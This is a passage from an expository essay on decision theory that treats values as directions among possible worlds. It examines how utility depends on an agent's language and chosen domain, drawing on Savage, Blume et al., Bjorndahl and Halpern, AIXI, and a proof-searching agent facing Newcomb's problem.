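# Values as Directions Among Possible Worlds, and How They Depend on an Agent's Language

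## Possible worlds, languages and what a direction among them is

In decision theory, an agent is anything that deliberates and acts, and its values make some outcomes better than others by its own standards. These values can be described as a direction, in that the agent's choices make some outcomes likelier and others less likely. The usual formal version is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possibility and ranks the agent's options by the expected value of those numbers. Frank Ramsey proposed a version of the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its best-known form in 1944. The idea is now common in economics, philosophy and agent foundations, a younger field that studies what agents with goals are and how they work.

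A utility function assigns numbers to a set of possibilities, called its domain. Someone has to describe that domain in a language with a particular set of basic terms. Some changes of language make no difference to the values, while others can alter what the agent appears to want.

### Worlds, propositions and languages

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces its subject with the example of Anne, who is working at her desk. She knows that her situation is part of larger ones, such as the house, the city, the planet and the galaxy. If this series has a limit, that limit is the actual world, or things as a whole. Things could have gone differently, in small ways or large, and each complete way they could have gone is a possible world.

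Nobody can think about a world complete in every detail, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* raises the option of using smaller alternatives, which cover every aspect under consideration and ignore the rest. In this working sense, a possible world is one complete way things could be, at the level of detail the chosen domain allows.

Suppose Nora is at home on a Sunday afternoon. A friend may or may not visit, and may or may not bring cake. The friend is the only source of cake, so this domain has three possible worlds: no friend and no cake (w1), the friend without cake (w2), and the friend with cake (w3).

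Philosophers commonly treat a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true. "The friend comes" is the set {w2, w3}. "There is cake" and "the friend comes and there is cake" are both {w3}, so the two sentences express the same proposition. With three worlds, there are eight propositions, including the empty set, which is true nowhere, and the full set, which is true everywhere.

A language consists of basic terms and ways of combining them. Nora's has the basic terms "friend" and "cake", which can be combined using "not", "and" and "or". To interpret a language, one has to settle what its terms apply to in every possible world, not just the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, whose only pets are two dogs. "John's dogs" and "John's pets" apply to the same animals in the actual world, but in a world where he keeps a canary, only "John's pets" applies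 to it. Goals can differ in the same way. Looking after John's dogs is currently the same job as looking after his pets, but that could change if he gets a canary.

An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things, states and relations in its model of the world. Nora's includes people, food and visits. The blogger srconstantin (2015) argues that if values are a function over states of the world, then one has to ask what a state of the world is, and the answer depends on the agent's ontology.

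### Utility and expected utility

Suppose Nora's utilities for the three worlds are 0, 1 and 3. She is wondering whether to phone her friend and mention that the bakery on the corner is open.

| World | What happens | Utility | Probability without the call | Probability with the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | No friend, no cake | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| w2 | Friend, no cake | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| w3 | Friend and cake | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

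With n worlds, probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u₁ to uₙ, the expected utility of an option is the sum of the products:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

This comes to 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9 without the call and 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.2 with it. If the call has no drawbacks for her, she should make it.

Nora's utilities represent more than the order in which she ranks the worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to find utilities using lotteries. The method is to find the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that would be exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for certain. For Nora that chance is one third, so she is indifferent between a visit without cake (w2) and a gamble with a one-third chance of w3 and a two-thirds chance of w1. If her utilities were 0, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 3,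 she would rank the worlds in the same order but make different choices. A coin toss between w1 and w3 is worth 1.5 on either scale, so she would choose it over a certain w2 if w2 were worth 1, but not if w2 were worth 2.

Not every agent has such numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries fit an expected-utility formula exactly when they meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Any outcome ranked between two others is as good as some gamble between those two (continuity). Mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, in the same proportion, never reverses their order (independence). People violate independence in a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, often without seeming irrational. For an agent whose preferences fail the conditions,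 no list of utilities fits exactly, so what follows applies only approximately.

### What remains when the scale goes

Nora's choices don't determine where zero lies on her utility scale or how large a unit is. If we multiply her utilities by 2 and add 5, they become 5, 7 and 11. The expected utilities become 6.8 without the call and 7.4 with it, so the call is still the better option. In general, replacing u by au + b turns every expected utility EU into a·EU + b, because the probabilities sum to 1. If a is positive, the ranking of options doesn't change.

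Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) describe what is left in *Geometry on the Utility Space*. The paper is about voting theory, where the options are candidates, but the same mathematics applies to worlds. The call changes the worlds' probabilities by d = (−0.1, 0, +0.1). The gain in expected utility is the inner product of u and d, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results: 0 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The entries of d sum to zero, because any probability one world gains is lost by others. Adding a constant to u therefore leaves the inner product unchanged, and multiplying u by a positive number changes the size of the result but not its sign. Only the sign matters for the choice, so the utilities can be treated as an arrow whose length is irrelevant and whose direction fully represents the preferences.

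Subtracting the average from each utility and scaling the result to length 1 gives a standard representative. Nora's utilities (0, 1, 3) become roughly (−0.62, −0.15, 0.77). With two worlds there are only two directions, one favouring each world. With three worlds the directions form a circle, and with m worlds they form a sphere of m − 2 dimensions. An agent that is indifferent between all worlds has no direction.

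A direction in this sense divides the possible changes in probability into improvements, losses and changes that make no difference. Moving from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) makes no difference to Nora, because a visit becomes likelier and cake less likely, and her expected utility stays at 0.9. A direction does not pick out a path, so which improvement she brings about depends on the options open to her. A single change she brings about also reveals little about her direction, because people with different directions can favor the same change. Her flatmate Tom, who would rather have the friend without the cake and has utilities (0, 3, 1), would also welcome the call, which raises his expected utility from 1.1 to 1.2.

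The direction also doesn't show how much an agent cares. Nora and someone desperate for company could have the same direction. Durand and colleagues stress that their standard representatives don't justify comparisons between people.

### Directions in place of values

In *Descriptive vs. specifiable values*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2022) proposes dropping the word "values" and speaking instead of "what directions a mind ends up pushing the world in". This is meant to make it easier to answer questions such as what gave an agent these values and not others, whether it will keep them, and how someone could change them. The answers look easy in the textbook model, where the agent contains a component that scores possible worlds and changing the scoring changes what the agent brings about, but humans have no clear component of that sort.

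Earlier the same year, tsvibt (2022), in *Control*, listed assumptions that people tend to make, without stating them, when they use the word "values". The list includes the assumptions that some values are terminal (wanted for their own sake), that values stay stable while the mind changes, that they do not fundamentally conflict, that something in the mind represents the direction in which it pushes, and that there is a fixed world over which to define all values.

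The new phrase assumes less, but "ends up pushing" describes Nora's effects, whereas her arrow describes her preferences. If her friend takes the call as nagging and stays at home, Nora has pushed the world against her arrow. In *Control*, tsvibt connects the two for capable agents by saying that the target outcome sets the direction of the effects and the decision-making machinery sets their magnitude. That magnitude is meaningful, unlike the length of a utility arrow, because shifting 0.2 of probability is a bigger effect than shifting 0.1.

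tsvibt (2023) then warned that "direction" is "only a metaphor". The word suggests that a mind's effects have something compactly understandable about them, and they may not. The essay therefore changed its question from what determines the "direction" of a mind's ultimate effects to what determines their "directions". Two months later, in *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, tsvibt (2023) added that asking how one might point an agent already assumes an agent that can go in a specified direction.

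In the geometric version, if the four conditions hold and the list of worlds is fixed, an agent has exactly one direction unless it is indifferent to everything, in which case it has none. With a million worlds, that direction is a list of a million numbers, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the list has a short description.

A conflicted agent might have a range of directions rather than a single one. Suppose it has both Nora's preferences and Tom's, with no fixed weighting between them. Equal weights give (0, 4, 4), so cake makes no difference. Doubling Nora's weight gives (0, 5, 7), and doubling Tom's gives (0, 7, 5). Each mixture is a different direction, but the visit is better under all of them. Durand and colleagues prove more generally that, for populations, the mixtures of several agents' utilities are precisely the preferences that preserve every comparison on which those agents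 agree.

### Where language makes a difference

Renaming or reordering the worlds changes nothing, provided that each utility and each probability stays attached to its world. If Nora lists the worlds in another order and calls them A (friend and cake), B (no friend) and C (friend without cake), her utilities become (3, 0, 1) and her probabilities without the call become (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Her expected utility without the call is still 0.6 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.9, and with the call it is still 1.2, because each sum has the same terms in a different order. Translating "cake" into French has no effect either. Someone who reordered the utilities but not the probabilities would be describing a different agent.

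Language matters in three other ways. Some worlds may be indistinguishable in it, people may use its basic terms to state goals or measure distances, and a new language may replace it.

Without the word "cake" in Nora's language, w2 and w3 merge into a single possibility, "the friend comes". Suppose the bakery extends its hours while the friend's chance of coming stays at one half, so that the probabilities move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Nora's expected utility rises from 0.9 to 1.1, but the probabilities in the poorer language stay the same. "The friend comes" also has no fixed utility, because its average utility was 1.8 before the change and is 2.2 after it. Outcomes therefore have to be specific in every way that matters to the agent, a requirement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes for Leonard Savage's version of expected-utility theory.

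People can overlook a distinction even when they have words for it. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who has given up the religious law she grew up with but still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?". Had she asked "spicy or not?", she might have eaten something else. Aronowitz concludes that some of Masha's old values survive in the way she divides up her options. One could reply that this is a habit of attention, not a value. Either way, the division affects what she does, and a utility function defined over finished meals would leave it out. Aronowitz limits the argument to agents like humans, with limited computing power.

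The trouble with basic terms arises even when a language distinguishes every world. People rarely state goals by listing worlds. They say that they would rather have a dog than a cat, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out is ambiguous. It may mean that they prefer a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. A cat owner may mean that having both is better than having just the cat, and a dog owner that having just the dog is better than having both. Adding "all else equal" helps only if it is clear what else to hold equal, and people usually infer that from the basic terms of their language. This can be a serious problem, as in a standard example with weather words, where two languages describe the same worlds but differ in what "all else" includes.

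Distances have a similar weakness. Durand and colleagues measure how far apart two agents' preferences are by the angle between their arrows, after subtracting the average from each. For four or more options, they prove that this is, up to scale, the only smooth measure that treats the options as interchangeable and lets one agent's preferences move by the shortest route to another's without disturbing anything on which the two agree. Reordering the options doesn't change the angle, but splitting an option does, because the measure treats the listed options as symmetrical and the language determines which options are listed. For example, Nora and Tom are about 82 degrees apart over the three worlds. If we split w1 according to whether the radio is on, which neither of them cares about, the angle falls to about 71 degrees, although neither would choose differently in any situation.

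Replacing the language changes more, because it changes the domain itself. According to tsvibt, anyone who assumes a fixed understanding of what is possible forgets that the agent had to gain that understanding, and that gaining it may change the agent's values. Sometimes the replacement does no harm. In an example from tsvibt's *Control*, someone heats a house with materials that an alchemical handbook lists as "high in phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The householder then learns about oxidation and keeps burning the same materials under a new description. But suppose Nora discovers that "the friend" has always been a pair of twins taking turns. Her utility function has a number for the friend's visit but none for a visit from either twin, and the old numbers don't determine what the new ones should be.

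## Choosing which possibilities the values range over

Nora's three worlds suit one phone call on one Sunday. They leave out the weather, what her friend gave up to come, and everything that happens on Monday, so her utilities can't depend on any of those.

Values can be defined over physical configurations, whole histories of the world, sequences of the agent's own actions and observations, states of the agent's model, or coarse descriptions written for a single decision. They can also be defined over complete theories in a logical language, though this has its own problems. A more detailed domain can express more values, but it is harder to work with, and past a certain point any behavior fits some values defined over it.

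### Configurations, histories and models

A physical configuration specifies where everything is at one moment. It includes the world outside the agent's head, so a desire for a village to have clean water is satisfied only by configurations in which the village has it. But a configuration leaves out how things came about. Suppose a museum could either restore a damaged painting, or burn it, hang a perfect copy and destroy every trace of the switch. Both options would produce the same configuration, so the values of anyone who prefers the restoration must range over whole histories.

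Histories can express this preference, but there are too many histories to assign each a number individually. Ten yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations at each moment, and therefore 1,024⁵, or about 10¹⁵, histories over five moments. People use rules instead, such as adding up a score for each moment. Adding scores brings back part of the problem, because if Friday's score depends only on Friday's configuration, returning a book on Friday is worth the same whether or not the borrower promised on Monday to do it, unless some record of the promise survives.

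A physical domain also depends on a theory of physics. Nora cares about friends and cake, so someone would have to work out which arrangements of particles contain them, and a better theory of matter could make the whole list of arrangements obsolete.

If the possibilities are states of the agent's own model, that translation isn't needed, because Nora's model already contains friends and cake. But a utility can attach either to what the model depicts or to the state the model is in. Suppose a hypnotist offers to make Nora believe that her friend is sitting opposite her, eating cake. Her present model predicts that nobody will come, so if she goes by that prediction, the offer is worth 0. If her utilities attach to her future beliefs, the offer is worth 3, and she can get what she wants by deceiving herself.

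### Sequences of actions and observations

One way to avoid assumptions about what the world contains is to let the values range over what the agent does and perceives. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes AIXI and the related measure of machine intelligence in terms of expected cumulative reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard.

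In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the reward total with any continuous utility function over histories of actions and percepts, so the percepts no longer have to include rewards. "Continuous" means that as a history unfolds, the range of utilities it could still end up with shrinks to a single value. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing is worth nothing.

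Any behavior maximizes some utility function over histories, even if we require the function to be continuous. Suppose someone taps the table at every step, whatever happens. Give utility 1 to every history without a missed tap, and 1 − 2⁻ᵗ to every history in which the first missed tap comes at step t. This function is continuous, and tapping maximizes it. So we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it maximizes some utility function over its histories, unless we restrict the function further.

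Choosing the possibilities also means deciding whether a history can end. Some of the programs that AIXI considers predict a few percepts and then run forever without producing another, and no algorithm can identify all the programs that do this. Suppose that after some history, a hypothesis gives probability 0.5 to one possible next percept and 0.3 to the only other. The missing 0.2 could be the chance that the interaction ends there, which some researchers interpret as the agent's death. In that case, finite histories are also possibilities and need utilities. Or the missing 0.2 could be ignorance about what comes next, so that it might belong to any continuation. For this second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule, which values each option as if the missing probability were assigned in the worst way.

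The choice can reverse a preference. In one of their examples, action 1 safely earns a reward of 1, while action 2 earns 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If a history that ends keeps only the rewards so far, always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so action 1 is better. Under the pessimistic rule, the agent assumes the worst continuation after the interaction ends, but because the lowest reward in this environment is 1, that continuation still gives 1 at every step. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3, making it the better choice. If rewards of 0 were possible, the two calculations would agree.

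Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. So even in a domain with so few assumptions about the world, someone has to decide which sequences count as possibilities.

The more serious objection is that many values concern things the agent will never observe. Suppose a donor pays for a village well and receives photographs and reports. The donor's history is the same whether the well is real or a perfect fraud, so no utility function over histories can rank one above the other, even though the donor would prefer the real well.

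One reply is to assign each history the expected value of the world given that history. If a real well is worth 10, a fraud is worth 0, and the reports make a real well 90% likely, the history gets 9. Averaging these numbers leads to the same choices as averaging over worlds directly. But the 9 depends on what the donor believes about wells and fraud, so the probabilities still rely on assumptions about what the world contains.

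### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

Decision theorists usually divide the possibilities into what the agent is uncertain about and what the agent cares about. The classic version is in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954). He describes someone making an omelet, with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, still in its shell.

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
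|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

The columns are states of the world. The entries are outcomes, which Savage calls consequences, and they can be anything that might happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, so each row is an act, and two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage splits each of the two states by the answer, which makes four. If a ruined omelet would call for another decision, the acts become plans, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is ruined.

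Savage's postulates require, among other things, that a person can compare any two acts and that the comparison does not depend on states in which both acts have the same outcome. Savage's result, as summarized in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, is that a ranking of acts that satisfies the postulates determines a probability for each set of states and a utility for each outcome, and that the person ranks acts by expected utility.

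Savage's omelet example has only two states, but the postulates behind his theorem require infinitely many, as Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) point out in *Constructive Decision Theory*. The postulates also require uncountably many acts, because every function from states to outcomes counts as an act. Even the omelet example, with two states and six outcomes, has 6² = 36 such functions, and the cook can carry out only three of them. The other 33 include some that produce a six-egg omelet even when one of the six eggs is rotten.

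*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that an agent shouldn't have to rank acts it considers impossible. It also objects that Savage's agent has no probabilities for its own acts, because acts and states belong to separate domains. Richard Jeffrey's theory meets both objections by assigning value to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does.

### Small worlds

If people fully followed Savage's scheme, they would have to choose one detailed plan for the rest of their lives, covering every contingency. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and says nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead confine their attention to a "small world", a simplified problem in which they can consider every state and act. Savage had no general rule for selecting small worlds and thought the selection might be a matter of judgment and experience. Binmore (2017) complains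 that modern followers of Savage's theory treat it as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

An outcome in a small world can include cases that the agent values differently, as "the friend comes" did when Nora's language had no word for cake. Suppose a homeowner hiring someone to fix the roof uses "job done" as an outcome. It covers both "done well", which is worth 10 to the homeowner, and "done badly", which is worth 2. Builders A and B always finish, but A does the job well 90% of the time and B does it well 50% of the time.

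- Hiring A is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2.
- Hiring B is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

A utility function with one fixed number for "job done" ranks the two builders equally, whatever that number is. It can also put options in the wrong order. Suppose builder C does perfect work, worth 10, but fails to turn up 20% of the time, and a failure to turn up is worth 0. Hiring C is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, more than hiring B. But if "job done" has a fixed positive value v, hiring C is worth only 0.8v and hiring B is worth v, so the function wrongly ranks B above C.

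The coarse outcome would do no harm if every builder who finished the job had the same chance of doing it well. If that chance were 70%, the homeowner could value "job done" at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. So whether a small world is good enough depends on the available acts as well as the agent's values. A domain that works for one set of builders can fail when another builder bids whose chance of good work is different.

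Splitting "job done" in two may not be enough, because "done well" can still leave open whether the work took a day or a month, and whether the neighbors complained. Listing every way the uncertainty about one decision could turn out is not enough either. Schipper observes in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* that even such a list is a small world in Savage's sense, because it covers only the actions and consequences relevant to that decision.

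Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, draws the more radical conclusion that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences inside them. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, good or bad, that compares the decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. This seems right for the homeowner. Someone who objects that "job done" leaves out the quality of the work has found a fault in the comparison, which calculating with the coarse outcome would not have revealed.

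### Building the domain from choices

Savage's theorem takes the states and outcomes as given. Blume and colleagues start from the things people choose between, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and construct the states and outcomes from preferences.

The agent has a finite list of primitive choices and a finite list of yes-or-no tests, which it can combine using "not" and "and". If a and b are choices and t is a test, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice. For Nora, one such choice is "if the bakery is open, phone; otherwise, stay quiet". Choices are therefore small computer programs, and we can describe an agent's preferences between them without mentioning states or outcomes.

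An atom is a full set of answers to the basic tests, so n tests give 2ⁿ atoms. The agent also has a theory, a set of sentences it takes to be true of the world, which can rule out some atoms. The language of "friend" and "cake" has four atoms. Nora's theory that cake comes only with the friend rules out one, which leaves her original three worlds.

Suppose two lists of choices have the same length and, in every atom the theory allows, lead to the same primitive choices with the same number of repeats. Under the main axiom, cancellation, the agent can't then rate every choice in one list at least as highly as its partner in the other, with one of them strictly higher. For example, one list could be "phone" and "stay quiet", and the other "phone only if the bakery is open" and "phone only if it is closed". Whether the bakery is open or closed, each list leads to one call and one silence. So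 if Nora likes phoning regardless at least as much as phoning only if the bakery is open, she must like phoning only if it is closed at least as much as staying quiet. The axiom implies transitivity and a version of Savage's rule about states in which two acts agree.

Blume and colleagues prove that preferences over these programs fit an expected-utility formula exactly when they satisfy cancellation. If the agent can compare every pair of choices, one probability distribution and one utility function are enough, and the atoms can serve as the states. If it can't compare some pairs, a slightly stronger form of cancellation gives a set of probability distributions with a single utility function, and the agent prefers one choice to another only when that choice has higher expected utility under every distribution. Each state must then specify both an atom and a way of filling the gaps in the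 agent's preferences, as if the agent were uncertain about its own tastes.

The theorem doesn't provide a unique domain. Suppose that whether the bakery is open is the only test, and that the values of Nora's four options, measured relative to staying quiet, are 0.8 for phoning in any case, 0.6 for phoning only if the bakery is open, 0.2 for phoning only if it is closed, and 0 for staying quiet. Different accounts give exactly these values. On one, she thinks the bakery is open with probability 3/4, and a call is worth 0.8 either way. On another, the probability is 1/2, and a call is worth 1.2 when the bakery is open and 0.4 when it is closed.

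On the second account, "phoned with the bakery open" and "phoned with the bakery closed" are different outcomes, so Nora's direction among the outcomes changes. Allowing randomized choices and adding a continuity condition fixes the expected utilities except for their zero and unit, but doesn't settle which account is right. Blume and colleagues conclude that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

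Money sometimes provides that justification. Suppose the outcomes are $50,000 and nothing, and an investor ranks 100 Google shares strictly between them. With only one state, the shares would have to be equivalent to $50,000 or to nothing, so the theorem for fixed outcomes needs at least two states, one where the shares are as good as $50,000 and one where they are worthless. The investor may have no words for the difference between these states. That theorem also requires more of the agent. There must be a best and a worst outcome, and the agent must be able to rank all the outcomes and their mixtures in an order that doesn't depend on the results of the tests.

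In this framework, if "hire A" and "hire B" are primitive choices and the homeowner prefers A, the construction gives the two choices different outcomes, even if the language has no term for quality. Nobody has to put a single number on "job done". But the construction doesn't identify quality as the reason for the preference, so it gives no guidance about a new builder the homeowner hasn't yet compared with the others.

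Different agents can also have different domains. Blume and colleagues imagine one investor who studies price-earnings ratios and another who consults astrological tables, neither of whom understands the other's terms. They can still trade, because both understand "buy 100 shares" and "sell 100 shares". But the angle between their utility arrows would be meaningless, because they have no common list of outcomes.

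### Two descriptions of one event

Because tests are sentences, the framework allows an agent to value an event differently depending on how it is described. The main example is a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years, compared with 100, 77 and 22 for radiation. The other group read the same facts as numbers of deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. In the group that read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the group that read about deaths.

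In Savage's framework, both descriptions pick out the same set of states, so the framework cannot represent this pattern. Blume and colleagues treat "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as separate basic tests. Unless the agent's theory includes their equivalence, the states built from its preferences can include some in which one test is true and the other false. "If the survival figures hold, have surgery" and "if the mortality figures hold, have surgery" are then different acts, and the agent can value them differently without violating cancellation. Once the theory includes the equivalence, cancellation requires the agent to be indifferent between the two acts. An experimenter who accepts the equivalence can measure the strength of the effect by the probability the agent gives to states in which only one of the tests is true.

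Two tests can also be equivalent purely by logic. An act that pays if "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" is true has the same payoff as one that pays if "not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))" is true, but few people would notice. The theorems of Blume and colleagues still hold when agents treat logically equivalent tests as different, provided that only finitely many tests appear in the agents' choices.

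So expected-utility theory can represent people who are subject to framing, but this doesn't settle what those people value. A patient who switches treatments when the figures are given as deaths instead of survivors may care about the wording, or may have missed that 90 survivors means 10 deaths, and the representation is the same in both cases. One test would be to point out the equivalence. If the patient then chooses the same treatment under both descriptions, the discrepancy was in the patient's theory of the world, and it would be a mistake to write it into the utility function.

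### Actions that leave something open

People often choose between actions without knowing exactly what the actions involve. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, consider a policymaker deciding whether to raise the minimum wage to $15. This description of the action specifies the wage, but not whether businesses will close or automate jobs.

Bjorndahl and Halpern write do(φ) for the action of making the sentence φ true. Doing nothing is do(true), since "true" already holds. Because φ may not settle everything about the resulting state, the agent has a selection function, which takes a starting state and a sentence and picks out the "closest" state in which the sentence is true. The idea comes from Robert Stalnaker's 1968 account of statements about what would have happened. Closeness depends on the agent, and Bjorndahl and Halpern recover it from the agent's preferences.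 Given a starting situation, atom X is at least as close as atom Y if the agent is indifferent between "make X or Y true" and "make X true".

This gives agents another way to differ. Suppose Nora and her mother both assign utilities of 0, 1 and 3 to Nora's three worlds, and both know that there is currently no friend and no cake. They can either get the friend to come or toss a coin to decide between a visit with cake and no visit. The coin toss is worth 1.5 to both of them. Nora assumes that a friend who comes at short notice won't bring a cake, so the visit is worth 1 to her and she prefers the coin toss. Her mother would never visit anyone without a cake and assumes the same of the friend, so the visit is worth 3 to her and she prefers the visit.

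We would ordinarily say that Nora and her mother have different beliefs. In Bjorndahl and Halpern's model, however, probabilities apply only to the starting state, so the two have the same beliefs and values but different selection functions. Anyone inferring a person's utilities from choices between loosely described actions therefore has to know how that person fills in the details.

Their theorem assumes complete preferences in a language with finitely many basic terms. The agent must also be able to compare actions that make any atom true, or either of any two atoms. Besides cancellation, there are three axioms:

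- Making something true only when it is already true is as good as doing nothing.
- In a fully described starting situation, an ambiguous action is exactly as good as one of its more precise versions.
- Closeness is transitive.

If the preferences satisfy all four, there are probabilities, utilities and a selection function that together represent them. The outcomes are states, so a separate set of outcomes is unnecessary.

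The axiom about ambiguous actions is the most demanding. If Nora thinks her friend is as likely as not to bring cake, she would value "get the friend to come" at 2, halfway between the visit without cake and the visit with it. This is reasonable, but it violates the axiom, because she isn't indifferent between the ambiguous action and either of its precise versions. To satisfy the axiom, her language would need a test that determines whether the friend brings cake, such as whether the bakery is open, and her uncertainty would have to be about the result of that test.

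The axiom also implies that logically equivalent descriptions of an action have equal value. Bjorndahl and Halpern suggest that people might react differently to "every citizen is paid at least $15" and "every business owner must pay at least $15". The theorem can accommodate this only if the two sentences aren't logically equivalent in the language.

The states in the proof also contain more information than the agent's sentences can express. Each state is a pair of atoms, one for how things are and one for how they were before the action. Only the current atom determines which sentences are true, but the utility can depend on both. Two states can therefore satisfy the same sentences but have different utilities.

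## Using logical theories as the possibilities

Blume and colleagues built states out of full sets of answers to an agent's tests. Complete theories, a more general notion from logic, can serve the same purpose. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that settles every sentence of its language as true or false. It leaves out nothing its language can express, so we can identify possible worlds with complete theories, and the language then determines which worlds there are.

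### How many worlds a language has

Suppose Nora's language has three basic yes-or-no sentences: "the friend comes", "there is cake" and "the bakery is open". If every combination of answers is possible, there are 2³ = 8 complete theories, because the three answers also settle every compound sentence, such as "the friend comes or the bakery is closed". Adding a fourth basic sentence, "it is raining", splits each theory in two, for a total of 16.

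The directions among m worlds form a sphere of m − 2 dimensions, so the sphere has 6 dimensions for 8 theories and 14 for 16. We can carry every direction in the smaller language over to the larger one by giving the same number to any two theories that differ only about rain. These directions fill only a 6-dimensional part of the larger sphere, and all the others depend on rain.

Suppose Nora wants company on rainy afternoons and wants to be alone on dry ones. She gives utility 1 to the 8 theories in which it rains and the friend comes, or neither happens, and 0 to the other 8. In the smaller language, each theory covers one case worth 1 and one case worth 0, so she can't express what she wants by giving each of the 8 theories a fixed utility.

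Some combinations of sentences are impossible, and some new sentences add no worlds. If there is cake only when the friend comes, the 8 theories are reduced to 6 and the 16 to 12, so the directions have 4 and 10 dimensions respectively. If "party" means "the friend comes and there is cake", adding it to the language creates no new theories.

Assigning utilities is harder in a language that can describe whole numbers. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can neither prove nor disprove some sentences if it is consistent. Adding either such a sentence or its negation gives a consistent theory that leaves further sentences undecided, so the axioms have infinitely many complete extensions. No program can list all the sentences of even one of these extensions. An agent could assign utilities to the extensions only by a rule, and some rules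 give utilities that no program can compute.

An agent also can't tell in general which theories are consistent. It can check all 8 combinations of truth values for 3 basic sentences, but 300 sentences have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once a language has words like "every" and "some", no algorithm can correctly decide for every finite list of sentences whether the list is consistent. A search for a contradiction will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise may never end.

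### Newcomb's problem as a program

The problem with consistency is worse when a theory describes the agent itself. If the agent is a deterministic program, its code determines what it will do, so a theory in which it does something else is inconsistent. The agent therefore seems to have only one possible action.

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) shows how such an agent could still compare its options. His example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and has put $1,000,000 in a second box only if it expected the agent to take the second box alone. The agent can take the second box (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). Some philosophers recommend taking both, since the contents are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000. Others object that people who take both generally leave with only $1,000.

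In Slepnev's version, a program for the world calls the agent's program twice, first to decide whether to fill the second box and then to decide whether to add the $1,000. The agent can read the code of both programs, so nothing is random or hidden. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if I take this action, the outcome is that". It then takes the action with the best outcome it has found.

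Two proofs are easy to find. If the agent takes action 1, the world program fills the second box and adds nothing, so the outcome is $1,000,000. If the agent takes action 2, the program leaves the second box empty and adds $1,000. The agent therefore takes action 1.

There seems to be a problem with this, because the agent never takes action 2. In ordinary logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever its conclusion, so "if I take action 2, the outcome is $5,000,000" is also true. Why doesn't the agent prove that sentence and act on it?

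Suppose the agent proved that if it takes action 2, it gets $5,000,000. Since that is the best outcome found, it would take action 2, making the condition true. The outcome would then have to be $5,000,000, but simple arithmetic shows that action 2 gives $1,000, so the agent's axioms would be inconsistent. So if the axioms are consistent, the agent never finds such a proof. The agent acts on only one "if" sentence, and its action makes that sentence's condition true.

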